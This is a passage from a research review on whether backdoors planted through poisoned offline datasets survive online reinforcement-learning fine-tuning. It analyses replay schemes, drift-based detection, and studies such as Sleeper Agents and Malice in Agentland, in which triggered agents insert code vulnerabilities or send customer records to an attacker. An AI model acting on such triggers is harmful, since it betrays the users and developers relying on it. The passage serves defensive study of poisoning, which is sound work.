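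Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, saw a similar problem with a running robot. Its return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000 when they trained it on online experience alone. Training on random samples from the old and new data combined prevented the fall but slowed later improvement.

Some algorithms, including IQL, load the offline dataset into the replay buffer and add new experience to it. Others fix the share of each batch that comes from old data. The best-known example, RLPD, takes half of each batch from the offline dataset and half from new experience (Ball, Smith and colleagues, *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, 2023). *Cal-QL* (2023) allows either approach, with a setting for the offline share.

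Both approaches remain in use. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, uses RLPD's half-and-half split, as does one version of the method in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025). He, Ye and colleagues (2025) also take half of each batch from offline data in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*. In their experiments, Dong and colleagues (2026) load the offline data into the buffer before online training starts.

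### How much poison stays in the batches

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 10% of the records in the offline dataset. If half of each training batch comes from that dataset and half from online data, an average of 5% of the batch is poisoned, however long the online stage lasts. Lowering the offline share to 25% reduces this to 2.5%.

With uniform sampling from a single buffer, the poisoned share shrinks as new records arrive. After N online steps it is:

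100,000 / (1,000,000 + N)

The last two columns of the table count the poisoned records drawn so far, assuming one update per step with a batch of 256 records.

| Online steps | Poisoned share, uniform | Poisoned share, half-and-half | Poisoned draws, uniform | Poisoned draws, half-and-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 7.7% | 5% | 6.7 million | 3.8 million |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 5% | 17.7 million | 12.8 million |
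| 9,000,000 | 1% | 5% | 58.9 million | 115.2 million |

Uniform sampling looks safer in the long run, but it draws more poison at first, when 10% of its samples are poisoned. The total poison drawn becomes equal only after about 2.5 million steps, and many fine-tuning runs are shorter. For example, He and colleagues fine-tune for a million steps, and the RLPD experiments in *Online Pre-Training* last 300,000.

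Over a million steps of half-and-half sampling, the algorithm draws each poisoned record 128 times on average. RLPD and similar methods often make several updates per step, which multiplies that number.

How long the offline records last also depends on the buffer's capacity. If a single buffer holds two million records, starts with one million offline records, and discards the oldest first, the offline records begin to disappear after a million online steps and are gone after two million. RLPD stores the offline records in a separate buffer, so they are never discarded.

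### What replayed poison does to the agent

Adding online experience to the offline data makes poisoned updates rarer but doesn't change their direction. If the agent never meets the trigger online, every record of a triggered state still comes from the attacker. Training in ordinary states may weaken the backdoor through shared parameters, but each replayed poisoned record reinforces it.

The effect of poisoned data on the critic can grow as the agent improves. The next state in a poisoned record can be an ordinary one that the agent visits online, as in Zhao and colleagues' attack. If the agent becomes more skilful and the estimated value of that state rises from 50 to 80, the target for the planted action rises from 50.5 to 80.2, with a false reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. The backdoor does not necessarily become stronger, because the values of other actions in the triggered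 state may rise as well.

Some algorithms also train the actor to copy recorded actions. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) does this with actions from the replay buffer, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage. An action's advantage is its estimated value minus the average value of the policy's actions in that state. This training keeps the policy close to all the data in the buffer. On ordinary roads, new driving data gradually outweighs the old, but in triggered states the attacker's records are the only data, so AWAC would keep the policy close to the planted action.

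IQL trains its policy in a similar way. It estimates the value V(s) of a state, leaning towards the better recorded actions, and then copies each recorded action with the weight:

exp(k × [Q(s, a) − V(s)])

Here k is a constant. If the planted action is the only one on record in a triggered state, V(s) should converge to Q(s, a), and the weight becomes exp(0) = 1. The policy then imitates the planted action, whatever the size of the false reward. In practice, the network's estimate of V(s) also depends on similar states, so the weight may be somewhat higher or lower.

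CQL and Cal-QL don't copy recorded actions, but their penalty has a related effect because it favours those actions over the policy's own choices. The penalty changes little while the policy still takes the planted action in a triggered state, because the recorded and chosen actions are the same. If fine-tuning moved the policy to a different action there, the penalty would favour the planted action again whenever a poisoned record was sampled.

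### Choosing the old records that resemble new experience

Lee and colleagues designed balanced replay to get the stability of old data without slowing improvement. A separate network estimates how much more common each pair of state and action is in online experience than in the offline dataset:

w(s, a) = d_on(s, a) / d_off(s, a)

The algorithm then draws records with probability proportional to w, so it draws old records more often the more they resemble the agent's current behaviour.

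This could accidentally filter out poisoned records. A white square that appears only in the offline data makes old records easy to tell from new ones, as does a harmful action that the agent no longer takes. If poisoned records had a hundredth of the weight of other offline records, their share of the offline draws would fall from 10% to about 0.1%.

However, the network has to detect the trigger. Gong and colleagues' median-velocity trigger is less conspicuous than a white square, and Zhao and colleagues' harmful actions resemble the recorded ones. Lee and colleagues measured only how balanced replay affects learning, so its value as a filter is untested.

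### Old data with new networks, and the reverse

RLPD has no offline training stage. It starts from randomly initialised networks and learns from old and new data at the same time, so it can't inherit a backdoor from earlier weights. But half of every batch comes from the offline dataset, so a backdoor could still form during online training if that dataset is poisoned. A developer who discards a suspect policy and retrains with RLPD on the same dataset may therefore reintroduce the backdoor.

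RLPD might still learn something other than the planted action. It omits the safeguards that offline methods use against overestimation, because the agent can try overestimated actions and correct the estimates. The agent can't make those corrections in triggered states it never visits, and there the critic might overestimate some unrecorded action even more than the planted one. Ball and colleagues found that RLPD does not work as an offline method, when every batch comes entirely from old data. However, they do limit how far its value estimates can stray by normalising the signals inside the critic. The trigger might therefore cause the planted action, a different mistake or no mistake.

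Zhou and colleagues' own method, Warm Start Reinforcement Learning (WSRL), keeps the weights of the offline policy and critic but discards the dataset. For the first 5,000 steps, the old policy acts without being updated, and its experience goes into the empty buffer. The algorithm then trains both networks with soft actor-critic, an ordinary online method. Even if the old policy has a backdoor, the buffer contains only real observations and true rewards, so the training batches contain no poisoned data. Whether the backdoor survives depends on whether the agent encounters the trigger and on how much training on other observations changes its response to it.

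Zhou and colleagues' measurements suggest that the old data could protect a backdoor as well as useful skills. When they reduced the offline share of Cal-QL's batches from 25% to 10%, 5% and zero, the critic's errors on the offline data grew, while its errors on new experience stayed small. Poisoned records are part of the offline data, so the critic's value for a planted action could also change a lot once replay stops. The initial 5,000 steps counteract this change. In a maze task, they kept the critic's errors on offline data small, which might also preserve a backdoor. The policy changed little in states relevant to fine-tuning but appeared to lose some information about other states, which would include triggered states if the agent never encountered them.

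A developer can also keep only the old policy or only the old critic. In some of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, starting from the old critic brought no extra benefit. The old policy, which is the network that would take the planted action, was crucial for fast learning in the kitchen tasks.

WSRL also shows that developers don't always need the old data to get good results. In a peg-insertion task on a real robot, it raised the number of successes from 13 to 20 out of 20 attempts in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes spent collecting the initial data. SERL's method, which kept the offline data in its buffer, failed all 20 attempts after 50 minutes.

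### Keeping the old policy itself

Policy expansion, or PEX, keeps the offline policy frozen and trains a new policy beside it. In each state, both policies propose an action. The algorithm picks between the proposals according to their estimated values, and the probability of picking the old policy's action is:

exp(Q_old/α) / [exp(Q_old/α) + exp(Q_new/α)]

The temperature α controls how strongly the choice favours the action with the higher value. With 1/α = 3, a setting that He and colleagues use, the algorithm picks the old policy's action 95% of the time if its value is higher by 1, 50% if the values are equal and 5% if its value is lower by 1. In tests the algorithm always picks the action with the higher value.

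The frozen policy keeps its backdoor because its weights never change. The agent could still behave well if the new policy proposed a good action and the critic ranked it above the planted one. But the critic starts with its offline weights, and in He and colleagues' implementation both the critic and the new policy continue to learn from the offline data. If those data are poisoned, the critic would keep overrating the planted action in triggered states, and the new policy could learn to propose it too.

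The table lists what each method keeps during the online stage.

| Method | Offline data in the batches | Offline weights | Limit on departing from old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | Yes | Policy and critic | Policy stays close to all data so far |
| IQL | Yes, in a shared buffer | Policy and critic | Policy copies recorded actions |
| Cal-QL | Chosen share, or a shared buffer | Policy and critic | Penalty favours recorded actions |
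| RLPD | Half of each batch | None | None |
| Balanced replay | Mostly records that resemble new experience | Policies and critics | None |
| PEX, as He and colleagues use it | Half of each batch | Critic and frozen policy | Old policy can still choose actions |
| WSRL | None | Policy and critic | None after the first 5,000 steps |

### Poisoned rewards that do harm only online

Studies of other kinds of corruption show that damage from the offline stage can carry over into online training. Yu, Kang and Zhang (2024), in *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL*, altered only the rewards in the dataset and used no trigger. The agent performs normally after offline training and gets worse when online training begins.

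The attack inflates the estimated values of all actions, including those the dataset doesn't cover. Suppose a good action is worth 5 and a bad one is worth 1, and a cautious offline method estimates them at 5 and 0. If the poison adds 6 to both estimates, they become 11 and 6. The agent still prefers the good action, so it passes its tests. Online, it keeps taking the good action and learns that it is worth only 5. The bad action is still estimated at 6, so the agent tries it.

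An earlier manuscript of the paper, *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, describes experiments in which agents trained offline with CQL and then online with soft actor-critic, or with a similar value-learning method in Frozen Lake. In that game, the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. The online environment was clean, but the agents kept the poisoned buffer from offline training. In Frozen Lake, the attack reduced the average return during fine-tuning from 0.65 to 0.3. In the robot tasks, the researchers altered 2% of the records, and the return fell from 3,000 to 2,600 for a hopping robot and from 3,800 to 2,500 for a walking robot. Without poisoning, the walking robot's return varied between 3,200 and 4,000, so part of its drop may be ordinary variation.

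Yu and colleagues expect agents to recover eventually because the attacker cannot interfere online. That is reasonable for their attack, because it makes the agent try the actions it overrates and so discover their true value. That reasoning would not apply to an action planted in a state the agent never reaches. The attack also shows that an agent can perform normally after offline training and still have harmful weights, even without a trigger.

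### Random corruption and a frozen policy

He and colleagues studied noise instead of a planted behaviour. They corrupted 30% of the offline data and half the online data, changing the observations, actions, rewards or next states. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with PEX and with RPEX, their more robust version of PEX.

They found that corruption leaves the offline policy with small probabilities of taking many poor actions. This matters little in tests that always use the policy's most likely action, but it wastes time when the policy explores. In a small maze, He and colleagues report a path length of 18.4 without corruption and 27.6 with it. RPEX adds a correction to the choice between the old and new policies' actions:

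κ × [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / π(a | s)

The correction is strongly negative for actions that are both rare and worse than average, and RPEX caps it when it is positive. RPEX reduced the path length in the corrupted maze to 20.4.

The main experiments used three simulated robots, four kinds of corruption and five random seeds. Robust IQL is a version of IQL that reduces the influence of outliers.

| Offline method | Score before online training | Ordinary fine-tuning | PEX | RPEX |
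|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 44.5 | 50.3 | 53.5 | 59.1 |
| Robust IQL | 58.4 | 54.9 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average score of agents trained with Robust IQL. The largest drop was for a hopping robot with corrupted observations, whose score fell from 78.3 to 29.2 but was 73.1 with RPEX. The online data were also corrupted, so these results don't isolate the effect of replaying bad offline data. In a separate test, keeping or dropping the offline data made little difference to RPEX's performance.

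None of this involved a trigger, and the correction in RPEX, though it makes an agent robust to scattered noise, would probably not stop one. Suppose a stray action has a probability of 0.01 and a value 1 below average. With κ = 0.1, which He and colleagues use in most experiments, its correction is 0.1 × (−1) / 0.01 = −10. A backdoored policy takes the planted action with high probability, and the poisoned critic gives that action a high value, so its correction would be close to zero or slightly positive.

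### Deleting part of the data

Wang and colleagues used triggers, but their agents had no online stage. They added camouflage records to the training data, which conceal the backdoor until the developer deletes them and retrains. They tested three offline algorithms on a hopping and a walking robot with a 10-step trigger. Before deletion, the trigger cut the return by an average of 10.1%. After the developer deleted the camouflage and retrained from scratch, the relative drop was larger in all six combinations of algorithm and robot, by an average of 23.4 percentage points.

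In three of the combinations, Wang and colleagues also released the backdoor by updating the existing policy with a method that approximates deletion. This took about 18,000 updates, compared with 500,000 for full retraining. The relative drops rose from 10.8% to 25.1%, from 12.8% to 33.4% and from −9.3% to 26.4%. A fairly short period of further training can therefore strengthen a concealed backdoor if it removes the influence of the records that were suppressing it.

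The mix of data a developer keeps for the online stage may therefore matter as much as the amount. Discarding the whole dataset, as WSRL does, removes both the poison and the camouflage from later batches. A filter that removed only the camouflage would leave the poison with nothing to counteract it. None of these studies tested online training after such filtering.

### When dilution strengthens a backdoor

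*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some small supervised models, a backdoor grew stronger as the poisoned share of the data fell, contrary to what the replay arithmetic might suggest. One experiment used a classifier of handwritten digits, with a white corner patch as the trigger. The researchers added the patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and changed their labels to 7. They then tested the patch on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried it in training.

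Adding clean data made the backdoor spread to new kinds of image. Without clean examples of 0 to 4, the classifier labelled 9.8% of patched digits other than 0 to 4 as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised that rate to 60.5%, while at most 0.3% of digits without the patch were labelled 7. Patched digits from 0 to 4 were almost always labelled 7 in either case.

The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave the cause of the strange label ambiguous. It could be the patch or the kind of digit. Clean examples of the same digits rule out the second possibility, so the model links the label to the patch. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is:

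L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With 5,000 poisoned examples, a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples.

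A language-model experiment with the same numbers of examples gave a similar result. The poisoned examples were lists of numbers that a model instructed to answer in German had written for a user called Michael. A second model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added the clean lists to the training data, it answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never answered other users in German.

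Unrelated clean data did not produce this effect in the German experiment, and neither did a simpler training algorithm. Dilution also weakened the backdoor once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. With batches of 256, the uniform replay buffer described earlier would reach that point after about 24.6 million online steps.

These were supervised models, trained without rewards or exploration. A dataset that is 10% poisoned already contains nine clean records for every poisoned one, so much of the contrast between them exists before online training begins, and further clean driving may add little. Still, a developer cannot assume that filling the buffer with clean experience will weaken a backdoor proportionally.

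## Experiments on game-playing and control agents

In published work, no one appears to have planted a trigger in an offline dataset, fine-tuned the resulting agent with a standard offline-to-online algorithm and then tested the trigger. Gong and colleagues poison offline datasets but continue the training offline. Wang and colleagues do the same when they delete camouflage records. Other researchers let backdoored agents keep learning in games and simulators, but they did not plant those backdoors through offline datasets.

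Five studies come closest to answering this question. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, planted a backdoor through an opponent that a developer might download as a practice partner. Ma and colleagues altered an agent's experience while it trained, and *BACKDOORL* used imitation. Yu and colleagues, in *BehaviorGuard*, retrained agents that carried backdoors from earlier published attacks. Only Gong and colleagues started from a poisoned offline dataset.

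| Study | How the backdoor got in | Further training | Trigger present during it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BACKDOORL* | Imitation of staged games | 200 epochs on 1,000 normal episodes | Probably seldom, not counted | Triggered win rate rose in three games and fell in one |
| Gong and colleagues | Poisoned offline dataset | 50,000 epochs on clean recordings | Not deliberately | Triggered return changed by −0.9% to 8.1% |
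| Ma and colleagues | Altered experience during online training | 1 million steps in one task, 5 million in another | Possible, not counted | Attack success fell but not to zero |
| Liu and colleagues | Rigged opponent during online training | 128,000 steps against normal opponents | Possible, not counted | Attack success fell from 83.2% to 69.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | Three earlier attacks | PPO retraining of unstated length | Not stated | Agents regained between 6% and all of the lost performance |

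### Training on more normal games

The attack in *BACKDOORL* starts by training an agent to lose as fast as possible. The attacker then stages games in which a scripted player tries to win until its opponent stands still, and from then on tries to lose. A network with memory learns to imitate this player. To test whether a user could remove the backdoor, the researchers generated 1,000 normal episodes and trained the backdoored agent on them for 200 epochs. They measured each win rate over 1,000 games.

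| Game | No trigger, before fine-tuning | Trigger, before | Trigger, after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant race | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% | 58% |
| Humanoid race | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% | −13% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% | 21% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% | 67% |

The last column assumes that fine-tuning did not change the win rate without the trigger, because the researchers report that rate only before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had raised the ant's normal win rate to 60%, the trigger would still have lowered it by 21 percentage points afterward, compared with 26 before, and the backdoor would have weakened much less than the table suggests.

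Win rates also don't distinguish ties from losses. When the trigger appeared, the humanoid racer tied 69.3% of its races and lost only 20.8%. Its win rate fell after fine-tuning, which the researchers attribute to overfitting, but without the share of ties after fine-tuning, it is hard to tell whether the agent did worse overall. The drop in win rate is too large to be explained by chance in the test games alone.

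In the ant race, the triggered win rate fell from 40.7% when 20% of the training episodes were poisoned to 32.6% when 30% were. The fine-tuned ant won 39.0% of its triggered races, so it behaved roughly like an agent trained with slightly more than 20% of its episodes poisoned.

This experiment may not have involved reinforcement learning. The researchers planted the backdoor by behavioural cloning and do not name the method they used for fine-tuning, but training for 200 epochs on a fixed set of 1,000 episodes suggests that it was also behavioural cloning. If so, the agent copied good play and never received a reward for its own choices. That would also explain why another 500 epochs barely changed the win rates, since further training changes an agent's weights little once it has learned all it can from a fixed set of episodes.

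Gong and colleagues gave their agents even less to learn when fine-tuning them on clean data. The clean data were the original records that the poisoned ones had replaced, so they came from the same drivers and robots as the rest of the training data. The fine-tuning lasted a tenth as long as the original training. The return with the trigger present changed little, and the largest rise was 8.1%, for Half-Cheetah.

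Even that figure understates the change. Before fine-tuning, Half-Cheetah agents averaged 3,847 without the trigger and 2,934 when it appeared every 20 steps. An 8.1% rise in the triggered return is about 240 points, or roughly a quarter of the 913 points lost to the trigger, provided that the normal return did not rise too. By the same calculation, the hopping robot's 3.4% rise recovered about 5% of its loss, and the car's 1.2% rise recovered about 4%. Fine-tuning on clean recordings therefore left nearly all of the damage in three tasks and most of it in the fourth.

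### Practice with true rewards

Ma and colleagues ran the longest test of further online training. They trained backdoored agents for another 1 million steps in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link chain, and 5 million in Pendulum, where it swings a pole upright, keeping all other settings the same. Normal performance hardly changed. The attack success rate gradually declined, but the backdoor was still present at the end.

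They also tried super-fine-tuning, which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate to remove behavior a network learned earlier. It works well on image classifiers. Here the attack success rate fell sooner than with ordinary fine-tuning, but by less overall, so part of the backdoor remained. Normal performance dropped sharply and did not recover.

The agents may have encountered their triggers frequently, but Ma and colleagues do not report how often. One of the Pendulum triggers they list is the reading for a horizontal pole, a position the pole passes through on many swings. Two others are the top speed in either direction, which a skilled agent should reach less often. If backdoors with the horizontal trigger faded faster, that would be good evidence that exposure to a trigger helps weaken its backdoor.

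Even if the agent encounters the trigger often during online training, it might learn little, because a single planted action can have almost no effect on its total reward. In Acrobot, the agent loses one point per step until the chain reaches its target height, and a backdoored agent normally needs about 114 steps. One wrong push might delay it by a step or two. An attacker who keeps the trigger in place makes the agent fail every time, but a trigger that appears only briefly during training lowers the total too little for the true rewards to correct the response quickly.

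Ma and colleagues' method of planting the backdoor could also slow its removal. In triggered states, their attack rewards the agent for taking the planted action and penalizes it by the same amount for taking any other. The agent therefore starts fine-tuning by overvaluing the planted action and undervaluing the alternatives. BAFFLE's records cause only the overvaluation, although CQL can also make the agent undervalue the alternatives.

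Ma and colleagues found that well-trained policies are generally harder to change. When they planted single backdoors in finished policies, the average success rate was 74.5%, which they report as 10.5% below the rate for policies poisoned from the start. They attribute this to a loss of plasticity, meaning that a network becomes less able to learn new responses as training goes on. If they are right, the same loss could protect an existing backdoor.

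#### A rigged practice partner

The attack by Liu and colleagues needs no false records. The downloaded opponent plays normally most of the time, but occasionally does nothing for four steps, which is the trigger. If the agent responds by also doing nothing for four steps, the opponent starts playing to lose. The agent then receives real points from the game, so it learns to copy the pause.

They tested fine-tuning in Surround, a video game in which two players leave walls behind them and try not to crash. The agent used PPO and a network with memory. After planting the backdoor, they fine-tuned the agent against normal opponents, in games where the backdoor response earned no reward. The last two columns show the agent's score when an opponent spends 10% or 30% of its steps on the trigger.

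| Extra steps | Attack success | Score, no trigger | Score, 10% trigger | Score, 30% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| 64,000 | 78.5% | 9.5 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| 89,600 | 72.3% | 9.6 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 102,400 | 69.7% | 9.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 115,200 | 71.7% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 128,000 | 69.5% | 9.4 | 6.1 | 3.1 |

The backdoor weakened during online reinforcement learning, but an opponent who knew the trigger could still greatly reduce the agent's score. When the trigger appeared on 30% of steps, the score fell by 67%, compared with 92% before online training.

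Sparse triggers lost far more of their effect on the score. With triggers at 5% of steps, the score rose from 7.0 to 8.7 and the relative drop shrank from 22% to 7%, while the attack success rate fell by only about a sixth. The agent may have learned to recover from brief lapses, or the timing of the triggers may explain the difference. The attack success rate was measured with triggers at random moments, but for the scores a separate network selected the most damaging moments. If that network learned its timing from the agent before fine-tuning, its choices may have suited the fine-tuned agent less well.

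Liu and colleagues liken fine-tuning to planting the backdoor with fewer triggers, which still works. In Pong, for example, the success rate was 33.4% with a 1% chance of starting the trigger and 55.4% with a 5% chance. The comparison is loose because PPO learns only from recent experience. Enough later play without the rigged opponent could in principle outweigh any amount of earlier play with it.

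Normal opponents sometimes pause too. When no trigger was present, the backdoored Surround agent did nothing for four consecutive steps at a rate of 0.7%. If that is a share of steps, and if its opponents paused equally often, the agent would have met its trigger about 900 times in 128,000 steps. A success rate near 70% would then mean that the backdoor had survived hundreds of encounters in which training could have corrected it. This is plausible for a PPO policy that strongly favors one action, since such a policy can need thousands of visits to change. But the estimate rests on two guesses, and counting the opponents' pauses would show how often the agent actually met its trigger.

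The agent in this test also had one of the stronger backdoors. Backdoor success rates across the three main games ranged from 31.4% to 91.3% and were higher for networks with memory. Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors survived better in language models, so the weaker ones in this study may fade faster than the table suggests.

### Plain retraining as a baseline

*BehaviorGuard* proposes a defence that works without retraining, but Yu and colleagues also tested retraining backdoored agents with PPO. The table shows scores for the three video games and win rates for the rest. The last column is the rise in the triggered result after retraining, divided by the drop the trigger caused before retraining.

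| Task | No trigger, before and after | Trigger, before and after | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 → 435.1 | 33.1 → 309.0 | 67% |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 → 762.1 | 114.1 → 752.0 | 105% |
| Pong | 16.9 → 7.1 | 2.1 → 3.0 | 6% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% → 37.3% | 18.3% → 27.7% | 31% |
| Sumo | 33.0% → 27.2% | 15.9% → 27.8% | 70% |
| Ant race | 49.9% → 48.9% | 18.8% → 37.4% | 60% |
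| Cooperative team, QMIX | 99.1% → 98.6% | 21.9% → 82.6% | 79% |
| Cooperative team, COMA | 95.1% → 95.7% | 35.7% → 82.3% | 78% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that retraining partly works for single agents and cooperative teams but fails in all the competitive games, though their figures show a less clear divide. In Pong, a single-agent task, retraining helped less than in any competitive game and ruined the agent's normal play. In Sumo, a competitive game, the trigger no longer made any difference after retraining, although the agent won less often than it originally had without the trigger. Retraining failed in the competitive games if success means fully restoring the original win rate, but it clearly weakened the backdoors.

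Yu and colleagues do not say whether these agents encountered the trigger during retraining. Several of their results nearly match those from Yuan and colleagues' SHINE experiments, where the trigger appeared at random steps. In You Shall Not Pass, the retrained agents won 37.3% without the trigger and 27.7% with it, compared with 38.4% and 27.8% in SHINE. The QMIX team's win rate with the trigger was 82.6% in both studies. Yu and colleagues therefore probably followed a similar procedure. If so, their baseline tests direct correction and provides little evidence about backdoors whose triggers never appear during retraining.

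The attack and three of the games are the same as in *BACKDOORL*. Training on normal episodes raised the triggered win rate by 15.2 percentage points in the ant race, 6.8 in You Shall Not Pass and 11.6 in Sumo. PPO retraining raised it by 18.6, 9.4 and 11.9. If only the PPO agents met the trigger regularly, exposure to it added surprisingly little. General changes to the policy or accidental triggers in the normal episodes could account for much of the recovery in both studies. The similarity could also be a coincidence, because the two studies started with different agents and probably trained them for different lengths of time.

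### Traces of a backdoor in normal play

The defence in *BehaviorGuard* rests on a finding that bears on fine-tuning as well. Yu and colleagues report that a backdoor slightly changes how a policy distributes its choices among actions, even when the trigger is absent. They measure this with a drift score. For each action k, they record the average probability μ and standard deviation σ in clean runs, and then compare the probability p at each step with that baseline:

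drift = ½ × the sum over actions of [(p − μ) / σ]²

If an action's probability rises to 0.45 from its normal 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05, it adds 4.5 to the score. In Breakout, backdoored policies had more widely scattered scores than clean ones. In Sumo, the scores were unusually concentrated, which Yu and colleagues attributed to the attack forcing the agent into a fixed strategy.

During use, the defence flags a step if its score is higher than 95% of the scores from clean runs. After five flagged steps in a row, it replaces the agent's action half of the time with the most common action at that point in clean runs. This raised the triggered win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 18.3% to 47.8%, and the triggered Breakout score from 33.1 to 517.8, which is above the original normal score. As with the planning in *Plan2Cleanse*, the backdoor stays in the policy. Yu and colleagues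 acknowledge that the baseline may need recalibrating when a developer updates the policy. Online fine-tuning is such an update, and a developer who has only the suspect agent may have no clean runs to recalibrate with.

If a backdoor changes the agent's behavior in normal play, online fine-tuning could correct those changes even if the trigger never appears. Such changes would also undermine the assumption that a poisoned policy behaves like a clean one whenever the trigger is absent. But training on true rewards only removes changes that lower the agent's reward. If a poisoned driving policy turns slightly more often than a clean one but keeps its lane equally well, the reward provides no signal to correct the extra turning.

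Ma and colleagues found no such difference with other measures. They ran clean and backdoored policies for 10,000 steps without triggers and compared the states the policies visited and the activity of their neurons. Plots of both measures looked nearly identical for the two kinds of policy. The findings are compatible because two policies can visit the same states while giving slightly different probabilities to actions they rarely take. Neither group tested whether these traces fade together with the backdoor during fine-tuning.

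### Short runs and uncounted triggers

In these studies, the backdoor usually decays only partially. Longer training might remove it completely, but apart from the tests by Ma and colleagues, the known training budgets are small. Liu and colleagues train for 128,000 steps, about an eighth of the million that He and colleagues use for offline-to-online training. If attack success kept falling at the average rate in Liu and colleagues' table, it would reach zero after about 780,000 steps.

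The measurements give little support for a linear decline. Attack success in Surround stayed close to 70% over the last 25,600 steps, and the win rates in *BACKDOORL* stopped changing after the first 200 epochs. Ma and colleagues trained for up to 5 million steps without eliminating their backdoors. A fast early decline may come from the policy adjusting to new opponents or new data, after which its weights change little and the rest of the backdoor remains. A longer run in Surround could test this with modest compute.

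None of the five studies reports how many triggered states the agents encountered during further training. The researchers knew the triggers, so they could have counted these states. Without that count, it is unclear whether the backdoor in Surround remained despite training on triggered states or because the agent never encountered any.

The studies also lack the controls needed to tell how much of any change is due to the backdoor. In *BACKDOORL*, for instance, the clean baseline comes from games between two normal agents, so it does not show how a clean agent performs against an opponent that stands still, before or after the same fine-tuning.

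These results should also be applied to poisoned datasets with caution because most of the agents had little left to learn. The Surround agent's normal score rose only from 9.0 to 9.4. An agent fresh from offline training may have much more room to improve, and Wołczyk and colleagues found that agents forget more when they have more to learn. This suggests that a backdoor from an offline dataset could fade faster than those in the table. However, replaying poisoned data would tend to slow the fading by renewing the backdoor, and the agents in Surround, Acrobot and Pendulum had no poisoned replay buffer because they used PPO.

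### Policy watermarks

Some developers train their policies to react in a specific way to a secret pattern so that they can prove ownership later. This watermark works like a harmless backdoor. The owner shows the pattern to a suspected copy and checks for the same reaction. Since a thief might fine-tune the stolen policy, a useful watermark has to survive further training, and tests of whether it does could also provide evidence about backdoors.

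Ma and colleagues describe one scheme, temporal watermarking, which identifies a policy from its action probabilities. They also compared its reward rule, which adds 10 points whenever the agent gives the chosen response, with their own attack. When they planted several responses at once, the rule had an average success rate of 66.2%, close to the 67.7% of their own method. Normal performance suffered more under the rule, averaging 83.1% of the target compared with 95.6% under their method. These figures don't measure how long the planted responses last.

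A watermark that survives online fine-tuning would be only partial evidence that a harmful backdoor would too. The watermark's owner chooses a response that barely reduces the agent's reward, so true rewards do little to discourage it, even if the agent sees the pattern every day. True rewards would discourage a planted action that drives a car off the road once the trigger appears in training. A watermark is better evidence when the patterns never appear during online training, because the harm of the response then has no effect on learning, and the survival of both the watermark and the backdoor depends on how much learning in other states changes the network.

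## Experiments on language-model agents and robot foundation models

A language-model agent reads and writes text, and software carries out any commands it writes. Developers usually train such a model first on fixed text, including demonstrations of the work it should do, and then by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. An attacker who poisons the fixed text can plant a trigger that never appears in those attempts. The question of whether a backdoor survives reinforcement learning therefore applies to language models as it does to driving agents. For a language model, the state is everything it has read so far, and the planted action is typically a harmful command.

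The match is not exact. Many of these methods learn no action values, so the backdoor is a high probability of writing the planted command rather than an inflated value estimate. The online stage usually trains on fresh attempts, without a replay buffer that could reintroduce poisoned records. Triggers are usually strings of text, and a made-up string is very unlikely to appear by accident. Developers also often penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, which could help preserve a backdoor.

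Most recent tests use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts each task several times, and the algorithm scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the average for those attempts. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat above-average attempts and less likely to repeat below-average ones.

### An early result from safety training

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). They trained models to write secure code normally but insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave a particular year. They then applied safety training, including reinforcement learning with PPO that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. As Zhan and colleagues recount, the backdoor stayed active, and in one configuration the triggered models inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often than before this training. Hubinger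 and colleagues considered chance and improved coding ability as explanations. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

Safety training has little to correct in a model that already behaves well without the trigger, so this result may not apply to an online stage that teaches new skills. The later experiments use reinforcement learning to improve the agent's performance on its task.

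### Reinforcement learning on the agent's own tasks

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to offline-to-online training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to handle customer requests for a simulated online shop, using about 4,000 demonstrations plus 200 poisoned ones. In the poisoned demonstrations, a harmless-looking notice in the customer's records led the agent to send those records to an attacker's server. They then ran GRPO on 200 shop tasks without the trigger, rewarding the agent only for completing the task. After three passes through these tasks, the agent's completion rate on its test tasks had risen by about 10 percentage points, and the trigger worked as well as before.

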